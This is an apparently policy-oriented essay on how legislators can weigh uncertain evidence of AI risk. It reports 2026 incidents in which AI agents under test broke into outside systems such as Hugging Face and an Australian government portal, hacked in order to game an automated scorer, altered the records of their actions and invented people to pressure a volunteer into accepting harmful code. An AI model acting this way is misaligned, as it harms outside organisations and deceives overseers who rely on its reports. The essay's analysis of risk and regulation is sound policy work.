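| Rule | Threshold | If the risk is 0.3% | If the risk is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report incidents | 0.2% | $10 million | $280 million |
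| Safety testing | 0.5% | −$400 million | $5 billion |
| Ban on new frontier models | 25% | −$198 billion | −$176 billion |

The reporting duty is worth having and the ban is not, whichever of the experts' two figures is correct. Their tenfold disagreement matters only for the testing rule. The legislator doesn't need an exact probability to decide on that rule, because the loss from adopting it if the lower figure is correct is much smaller than the gain if the higher one is. If one of the two figures is correct, the testing rule is worth having unless the legislator is more than about 93% sure that it is the lower one.

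The method's usefulness depends on which estimates the range includes. If it includes every estimate anyone has offered, from 1 in 30 million to 25% or more, almost every rule would fall inside it and the legislator would be no closer to a decision. A range that is too narrow lets whoever chose the experts settle the answer in advance. A fair way to choose is to require each expert to set out the steps to disaster, the evidence for and against each step, and what they assume governments will do. Estimates from people who can't do this should be left out, whether they are high or low.

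It also helps to find out what the range depends on. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A legislator can't observe the probability of a catastrophe, but can narrow the range by observing how fast AI is improving.

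## Weighing the evidence on AI risks available now

Lawmakers hear most about three AI disasters: a very large cyberattack, an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make, and the loss of human control over AI itself. The evidence for them is uneven. Criminals already use AI to break into computers. Trials of whether AI helps people towards biological weapons have had mixed results. Nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, but in 2026 three leading companies found that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and one of the companies took about three months to notice.

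### The incidents of summer 2026

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack. They usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out the most the model can do, and rely on isolated practice networks to prevent harm. In several tests in 2026, the isolation failed or someone had left the network open.

The most serious incident hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the platform's live systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

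The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the peak, as Forlini recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

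OpenAI first thought the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack, and some altered the records of what they had done. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier weeks, back to May, is the company's own.

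The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs, starting in April, in which the company's model Claude got into the systems of three outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it did have access after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular. In the worst case, Claude obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Meta confirmed an incident in another of Irregular's tests in August.

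On 18 July an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for statistics on health spending, but it reached no personal data. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's general address. The government closed the portal, and an inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

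In *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (2026), Deutscher explains that the agents in the Australian case had been asked to answer questions about Australia, not to take a hacking test, and went looking for private data when they could not find the answers in public sources. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI safety, linked OpenAI's agents to a similar attack on Data USA, a site that charts American public statistics. It also found an attack by AI agents on a university's digital library, but it is unclear who was running those agents.

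*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three more incidents in October. Agents in another firm's test probed the group's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data.

### Large cyberattacks

People outside the laboratories use AI for hacking too. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for this kind of misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a figure that includes only the people it caught. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that one AI hacking tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

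The NCSC also gave reasons for calm. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the tools offered no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

AI can add marginal risk here even if it gives attackers no new techniques. If 2% of organisations have left some old weakness open, a human team that can check 100 organisations a month will find about two victims, while an AI tool that checks 10,000 will find about 200 and do a hundred times the damage. The real multiplier is unknown. The NCSC's comparison with human attackers comes from incident reports, not from a controlled trial.

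The size of the rise is also uncertain. The NCSC warned on 3 November, three weeks before it reported the rise, that a surge in cyber incidents was coming. But experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI-assisted attacks have partly replaced older kinds of attack.

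Evidence of what AI can do without a human hacker changed quickly during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. They also wrote that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, a passage quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In research settings, agents had lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

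Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked two companies' systems for days with nobody directing them. OpenAI concluded that capabilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". "Reliably" may still be too strong, since nobody outside the company knows how many similar attempts failed. The targets in Anthropic's incidents were also much easier, and Claude got in by basic means such as guessing weak passwords.

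A catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 described is still an inference, since no known AI-enabled cyberattack has caused mass deaths. To kill many people through a power grid, attackers would have to get in, understand the machinery and stop its operators from restoring the supply. But the NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

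Defenders have the same technology. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of autumn 2026. Each fix protects only the organisations that install it. An NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### Help with biological weapons

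Nobody is known to have used AI to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, so the evidence comes mostly from trials. The best trials measure marginal risk directly. They randomly split participants into two groups, as in the imagined trial with 40 volunteers. One group gets ordinary tools such as the internet, and the other gets the same tools plus an AI model, often with its filters off. The difference between the groups' results is the model's marginal effect, which researchers call uplift.

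A comparison group is essential for judging how much risk a model adds. Even a model that correctly answers 90% of hard questions about viruses adds little risk if people with a search engine can find the same answers in an hour.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. If the group has only the internet, the trial measures everything that AI adds, whereas giving the group last year's model as well limits the measurement to what the new model adds. An AI-free comparison group is getting harder to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of their results.

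Three trials show how much the results vary.

- In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their written answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Chance could explain both differences.
- In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of about eight to ten people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.
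- In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

The Anthropic result is large, but the groups were tiny and participants only produced plans. The Active Site trial is much closer to the real danger because participants had to do physical work. Its result seems reassuring, but only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, too few to show much about the final outcome. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a 9-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a 6-point increase, which would nearly double the rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers combined the task results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical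 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped people more with planning than with laboratory work. This fits the main argument against the claim, that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Bengio and colleagues accept that these barriers may still hold people back, but find it hard to assess by how much.

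None of these trials can show what a later model would do. Active Site's volunteers used models from mid-2025, and developers had replaced most of those models by the time the results came out in early 2026. A finding of danger stays valid longer than a finding of safety. If a model gave real help with its filters off, a more capable successor probably would too, but a successor might also help where the old model did not. A trial also covers only the people who took part and the time they had. A trained biologist with a year might gain more from AI than a novice with a summer, or might already know the answers and gain nothing.

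Developers have had to make decisions despite this gap in the evidence. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. In Lohn's terms, this finding concerns plausibility rather than belief. The companies lacked proof of safety and did not claim to have proof of harm, although people often quote the finding as evidence of danger.

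Specialised AI tools for biology, which design or analyse molecules, raise a separate concern. Bengio and colleagues put the share of high-performing tools with potential for misuse at 23%. That figure is a judgement about what the tools could do in skilled hands, so legislators can't use it to estimate how many people with those skills want to hurt anyone.

### Loss of human control

People use "loss of control" for two different things. In the milder sense, an AI system does things its operators did not allow, and they fail to notice or to stop it immediately. In the full sense, people cannot regain control. The incidents of 2026 are examples of the milder sense.

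In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, gave seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
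| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a project volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

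Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, but that is not a rate to expect elsewhere. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and turned off the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents what was forbidden. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

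Anthropic's figures suggest a much lower rate, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is just as hard to interpret, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them Claude presumably never reached a real system that it could attack. It would be more useful to know how often Claude carried on after reaching one.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It points out that the models had been told they were in a simulation and believed it. This is partly convincing, but Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and that did not make it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that one of its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the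 internet it had found was fake. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. That was a single run, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from it.

The same defence works less well for OpenAI, whose agents broke through a barrier and then tried to hide what they had done. The setting did encourage them. The experts who wrote the test thought some of its problems might be impossible, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%, as Forlini reports. OpenAI also found that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", which suggests that the training itself rewarded it.

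Many researchers who fear losing control of AI worry about a system that pursues its assigned task in a way nobody wanted and treats supervision as another obstacle. The summer's incidents are small, real examples of this, so the agents' lack of goals of their own also matters less than it may seem.

This evidence doesn't show that an AI system could escape control permanently. To do that, a system would have to keep running after its developers tried to shut it down, find computing power elsewhere and resist further attempts to stop it. Hugging Face stopped the intruders in July, and OpenAI then deactivated its prototype. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Nothing disclosed since then contradicts that judgement. But the same report's judgement about cyberattacks held for only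 five months, so a legislator should ask for a newer assessment before relying on this one.

### Which claims of "no evidence" are out of date

An AI system has now attacked an outside organisation without a person directing it. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could fairly say that nobody had seen this happen. The incidents also contradict the claim that AI systems deceive people only when researchers prompt them to. In AISI's test, the agent tried to fool real people without anyone prompting it to.

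Lofgren's statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of AI causing mass casualties has held up better. The incidents killed nobody, and no damage disclosed so far comes near the $500 million that SB 1047 set as one of its thresholds. AI agents plausibly did engage in the kind of unsupervised conduct that the bill covered in the summer of 2026. People who opposed the bill because they considered such conduct science fiction should therefore reconsider, but those who doubted the scale of the harm have less reason to.

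Casado asked for the marginal risk of AI to be shown before any new rules. The NCSC has partly done this for cyberattacks by describing how AI makes them faster and cheaper, but it has not quantified the effect. In biology, the trial results are too imprecise to settle the question. None of this resolves Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts, because nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from a handful of break-ins.

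Sceptics can also point out that the incidents all happened during tests. AISI found no clear indication of similar behaviour elsewhere, and Anthropic says the filters on its public products would have blocked what its models did. This is a good argument against panic about publicly available chatbots, but a weaker one against rules for developers, because the victims were outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

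### What the record leaves out

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence on AI is biased in ways that hide some risks. Their first concern is that companies disclose information selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose.

Disclosure was better in 2026 but still incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts and brought in outsiders. But OpenAI decided which dates the outsiders could examine, and Australia did not learn of its breach for almost eight weeks. Irregular, the firm behind several of the tests, would not say whether other clients had been affected, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). There may therefore have been more incidents than those known.

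Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it is harder to detect whether the model still associates that group with worse jobs. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review of safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, which found that many of them mostly measure a model's general capability. A better score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is less open to misuse.

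Harms that have never happened don't appear in incident records, so ranking dangers by number of incidents puts a deadly pandemic from an AI-designed virus at the bottom, alongside dangers that are purely imaginary.

The last of these biases comes from industry money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Another study they cite found that 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019 stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethics. This doesn't prove any particular finding wrong, but legislators can't correct for missing studies.

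### What could make the risks look larger

Other biases work in the opposite direction, and Casper and colleagues say much less about them. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, a problem that also affects the extinction forecasts. Testers look for the worst a model can do, so they remove its filters and set it very hard tasks. This is the right way to measure a model's capabilities, but it exaggerates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The Australian incident matters partly because its agents were answering questions rather than taking a hacking test, though they too were in an internal evaluation.

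A count of incidents can also rise because more people are looking for them. Anthropic found break-ins dating back to April only because OpenAI's July announcement prompted it to check. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in late July, much of it due to increased attention.

Companies' desire for publicity may also distort the evidence. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model. It is hard to believe that the main facts were staged, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, the Australian government confirmed its own breach, and OpenAI now faces an inquiry into possible crimes. The desire for publicity could more easily influence how a company describes an incident,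 for instance when OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

These biases don't cancel out neatly, because selective disclosure mostly affects how many incidents we know about, while permissive tests mostly affect how often models seem to misbehave. Neither casts much doubt on whether the best-documented events happened. A legislator can therefore be fairly confident that AI agents have broken into real systems without permission, but should distrust any forecast of how often this will happen next year.

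### How well each claim is supported

In this table, "observed" means something happened to real people or organisations, even if it began in a test. "Shown in tests" means it happened only under controlled conditions. "Inferred" means people expect it based on other evidence.

| Claim | Grade | Date of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers use AI to break into organisations faster and more cheaply | Observed | November 2026 |
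| AI agents can carry out a long attack without human direction | Observed | July 2026 |
| An AI-enabled cyberattack could cause mass deaths | Inferred | Forecasts of late 2026 |
| AI helps people write better plans for a biological attack | Shown in tests, with small groups | May 2025 |
| AI helps novices with the laboratory work | Inferred; the main trial was inconclusive | Summer 2025 |
| AI could enable an amateur to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack | Inferred | February 2026 |
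| AI agents exceed their permissions and deceive people to finish a task | Observed | July 2026 |
| People could permanently lose control of AI | Inferred | February 2026 |

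## Choosing a rule that the evidence can support

The invented rules above had different decision thresholds: 0.2% a year for a duty to report incidents, 0.5% for safety testing and 25% for a ban on new frontier models. Cost explains much of the gap, but the case for a ban also rests on more claims. Its supporters have to be right that frontier models could cause the disaster, that the ban would stop local developers from building them, that developers abroad would not build them anyway, and that people would lose less from the ban than from the risk. If each claim were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

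A reporting duty needs much less evidence. It is worth having if a government would otherwise learn of some incidents late or never, and if it could act on the information. The break-in at Australia's health portal, which the government learned about almost eight weeks late, is good evidence of both conditions.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues use food to illustrate their distinction between substantive rules (what developers may do) and process rules (how they do it). A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A government that doesn't know what is in the packet has more reason to require a label, so ignorance can be a reason for a process rule.

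The argument is sound for rules that produce information somebody will use, but the labels can be misleading. A law requiring six months of tests before release is called a process rule, yet it keeps a model off the market just as a six-month ban would, so it needs stronger evidence than a duty to file a form.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives that a government could pursue without first deciding which AI risks are real. The table groups them by what they would reveal.

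| What a government would learn | Objectives |
| --- | --- |
| Who is building what | Registration of frontier models; basic facts about each model and its intended uses; records of computing power and where it is |
| How dangerous the models are | Public institutes that study and test AI; developers' own risk assessments; assessments by independent outsiders |
| What developers do to prevent harm | Plans to reduce risks to society; descriptions of security measures; descriptions of any shutdown procedures |
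| What happens after release | Regular monitoring reports; reports of serious incidents; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the documents can be trusted | Publication, with sensitive parts removed; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals'; protection for whistleblowers |

Most of these objectives require only documents. A developer with no way to shut down its systems could comply with the shutdown objective by admitting it. But the admission would be embarrassing, and a court could hold it against the company if other developers had a shutdown procedure. Casper and colleagues expect these risks to make companies more careful. The duty of care is hard to enforce while judges have no common practice to compare a developer with, and the documents would help with that too.

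Companies now have a reason to write less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opponent in court. A duty to document would partly solve this. But a company that must report its results could still avoid the tests most likely to produce bad ones, so the law or a regulator has to specify some of the tests.

Developers may object that 15 sets of requirements are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. That answers the objection for those three companies, but not for smaller firms that made no such promise. Documentation does take fewer resources than safeguards. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026),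 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Another worry is that information rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues concede that this happens, but argue that legislators would go further only if what they learned persuaded them, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from such knowledge. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and is now considering much heavier rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that in November the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. These came after AI agents had broken into outside systems, so new evidence is a plausible cause. It is also easier to extend a law than to pass the first one, and a company can reasonably count that as a drawback of information rules. The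 drawback seems modest, since the company can still oppose later proposals.

### Computing power as a reason to look closer

Many proposals decide which developers to regulate by the computing power used to train their models, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that developers might respond by moving their computing abroad or by favouring models that are more efficient but harder to scrutinise.

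A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today could build an equally capable model in three years with an eighth of that, well below SB 1047's threshold.

These are good reasons for governments not to use computing power to decide which models to ban. Officials can still use it to choose which models to examine first, a use that Tech Policy Press allows for. Test results would then determine any restrictions. A regulator who can lower the computing threshold, or add models with very many users, will miss fewer dangerous models. Incident reports may still reveal a dangerous model below the threshold.

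### How far the two camps now agree

In July 2025, all seventeen researchers who wrote the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy published a longer proposal in *Science* with three more scholars. This time they disclosed business ties, including Li's to World Labs. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that policy should help produce evidence faster, so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Bommasani also acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues had made both points about five months earlier.

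The scholars recommend four ways to get evidence, each with a different blind spot.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | What a model can do before the public has it | Developers in a hurry may cut the tests short |
| Disclosure | Which precautions a company takes and what its tests found | The company writes the account |
| Monitoring after release | How people use a model and what harm follows | It comes too late for harm that nobody can undo |
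| Protection for outside researchers | Faults that the developer missed or kept quiet | Outsiders can examine only the models they can reach |

Outside researchers need protection because the obvious way to check a safeguard is to try to get round it, and many companies' terms of use forbid this. Researchers who try may lose access or be sued. The scholars want a "safe harbour" for people who follow agreed rules and report faults responsibly. They also want anyone who tests a model to publish the conditions of the test, such as who paid, how long the testers had and whether they could report unfavourable findings. The review of the Hugging Face attack shows why these conditions matter, since OpenAI chose which week the outside investigators examined.

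The two proposals still differ. The scholars want governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would require risk assessments. The scholars also put more weight on marginal risk and warn against relying entirely on computing power. Casper and colleagues ask for registration, records of computing power and comparison of documents in court, which the scholars do not propose.

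These disagreements are about how to collect evidence, and a legislature could compromise on most of them. It is harder to decide what finding would justify a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues leave that to later debate, and the scholars mostly leave it to future research. The scholars do point out that governments already agree in advance how to respond to certain evidence in fiscal and disaster policy.

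### How much testing is proportionate

Under EU law a measure must be proportionate, and the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test for large-scale risks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) turn the legal principle into three conditions for judging whether a single test is proportionate. (Several of the 22 co-authors work for the European Commission's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity, and one holds a stake in the testing firm Irregular.)

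- The test must be suitable, which means that it tells the regulator something about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, pick up changes in ability, relate to a specific route to harm and follow good measurement practice.
- It must be necessary. If another test is at least as informative and less of a burden, the regulator should require that one.
- It must be balanced, so that its burden does not clearly outweigh what people learn from it. The burden includes money, staff time and access to sensitive parts of the model, and it weighs more on a small company.

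One example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model which lines of code contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but one that passes might still fail without it. If the model passes, the regulator would move to BountyBench, which is closer to how security professionals work, or CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and costs the most.

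Suppose a cheap test costs $10,000 per model and an expensive one costs $1 million. If 90 of 100 models fail the cheap test and only the other 10 take the expensive one, testing costs $11 million instead of $100 million. The saving is much smaller for the models that worry legislators most. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so a regulator would have to use the slow, expensive ones from the start.

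That conflicts with what some businesses want. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said government reviews of new models should take "a few days or a few weeks". A laboratory trial with novices takes months. Testers could start on an unfinished version of the model, but they would then have to argue that the finished one is not much more capable.

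The method does not determine how much burden a given amount of information justifies. Mougan and colleagues admit that this takes a value judgement, and they cite the precautionary principle as a strong reason to keep testing until the regulator is confident enough in the risk estimate.

### Measures that pay off either way

A legislature can also spend money on defences that would be useful even if AI added no risk. Suppose hospitals can replace their oldest computer systems for $100 million and avoid $150 million of losses from ordinary hackers. The replacement is worth buying even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero.

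Narayanan and Kapoor make such resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal. Although they are sceptical of extinction forecasts, this puts them close to Casper and colleagues on process rules. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four kinds of measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills needed for defence, those that help however AI develops, and those that make sense only if people remain in control of it.

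The case for this approach is strongest in cyber defence, given the NCSC's view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. In biology, companies that sell genetic material could screen their customers, which would obstruct an attacker whether they learned the method from a textbook or a chatbot.

These measures appear to be good value, yet governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* One likely reason is that ministers get little credit for preventing an attack. Another is that a company pays the full cost of securing its systems but shares the benefit with its customers and suppliers.

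Narayanan and Kapoor offer resilience as an alternative to restricting releases, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This doesn't show that resilience would be enough if AI is not an ordinary technology. Better-protected hospitals would do little against an AI system that people could no longer shut down, and customer screening works only if nearly every seller takes part. A legislature can still begin with these defences, because the case for them doesn't depend on the disputed probability of catastrophe, and then ask which dangers they don't cover.

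### If-then commitments

For those remaining dangers, a legislature can use if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the basic form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready.

People who disagree about the risk can still accept this method, because sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing. Karnofsky warns that it suits sudden, preventable disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

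Suppose a legislature fears that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The legislature has to make five choices. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. **The indicator.** This is uplift, the difference that the model makes to novices' success rate on a harmless laboratory task resembling the hardest part of the work.
2. **The trigger level.** The legislature considers a difference of 40 percentage points intolerable without safeguards. The trigger has to be lower, to leave time to respond.
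3. **The measure.** Developers may offer such a model only behind filters that hired experts have failed to get round. They must guard it against theft and may not release it as an open model.
4. **The judge.** A public agency chooses the testers and decides whether a model has reached the trigger.
5. **The deadline.** Safeguards must be working four months after the agency's decision.

Developers keep releasing better models, and the difference grows by 2 points a month. Trials start every three months, so a model may reach the trigger almost three months before the next trial begins. The trial takes two months, the agency's decision takes one, and the safeguards take four. The whole process can take up to ten months, during which the difference grows by 20 points. The trigger therefore has to be 20 points, half the level the legislature fears.

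A trial may also miss a dangerous model because it has too few novices or because the testers don't know how to get the best out of the model. Suppose each trial has a 20% chance of missing a model that is over the trigger. To leave time for a second trial three months later, the legislature has to lower the trigger by another 6 points, to 14. The chance that both trials miss the model is then 4%, but only if the misses are independent. Testers who don't know the right technique will probably miss the danger twice, so the second trial should use a different method. It also has to be large. The imagined trial of 40 volunteers had a margin of error of about 25 points either way, which is too wide to detect a difference of 14 points.

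A lower trigger produces more false alarms. If trials wrongly place one in ten harmless models over the trigger, a developer that runs four trials a year has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The agency could limit the harm from false alarms by requiring temporary filters after one positive trial and the full measure only after a second.

The speed of progress affects the trigger most. At 4 points a month instead of 2, ten months would use up all 40 points and the trigger would be zero, even with no allowance for missed tests, so the legislature should require the safeguards immediately. If developers prepared the safeguards in advance and needed only one month to switch them on, the original trigger could rise from 20 points to 26.

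### What happened when companies neared their own triggers

AI companies have set such rules for themselves since 2023, which gives some evidence of how the rules can fail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that these levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models did well on quick biology tests, but this did not show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.

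Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible trigger for safeguards when tests are poor, provided the safeguards are affordable. It is less useful for persuading others, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by the whole industry.

Karnofsky then led the company's rewrite of the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old version implied Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and that the new one doesn't. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a level, because doing so could be very expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz,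 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They have a point, and the current policy also commits Anthropic to regular risk reports. But both of Anthropic's reasons support a rule that binds every developer and has an outside judge. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

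The policy includes a trigger for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said in a filing for investors in early November 2026 that it might be about to reach this level, and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it declared that it had reached the level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

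The trigger worked fairly well, since it prompted action on a forecast, as recommended in the invented example. The measure is less impressive because, under the February version of the policy, reaching this level committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its safety plan, which Anthropic said were not hard commitments.

OpenAI ran into the same problems over cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had critical capabilities, paused some work and slowed the model's development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's threshold. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. It may have had good reasons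 after the Hugging Face attack, but when a company changes a rule just as it begins to constrain the company, outsiders can hardly tell whether the change improves the rule or weakens it. A law could let a regulator tighten a threshold at once but require public notice and an outside review before anyone loosens it.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 1 December 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for thresholds at which all leading developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Applying the same thresholds to all of them would address the fear of falling behind. But the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check, so it could turn out strict or almost meaningless.

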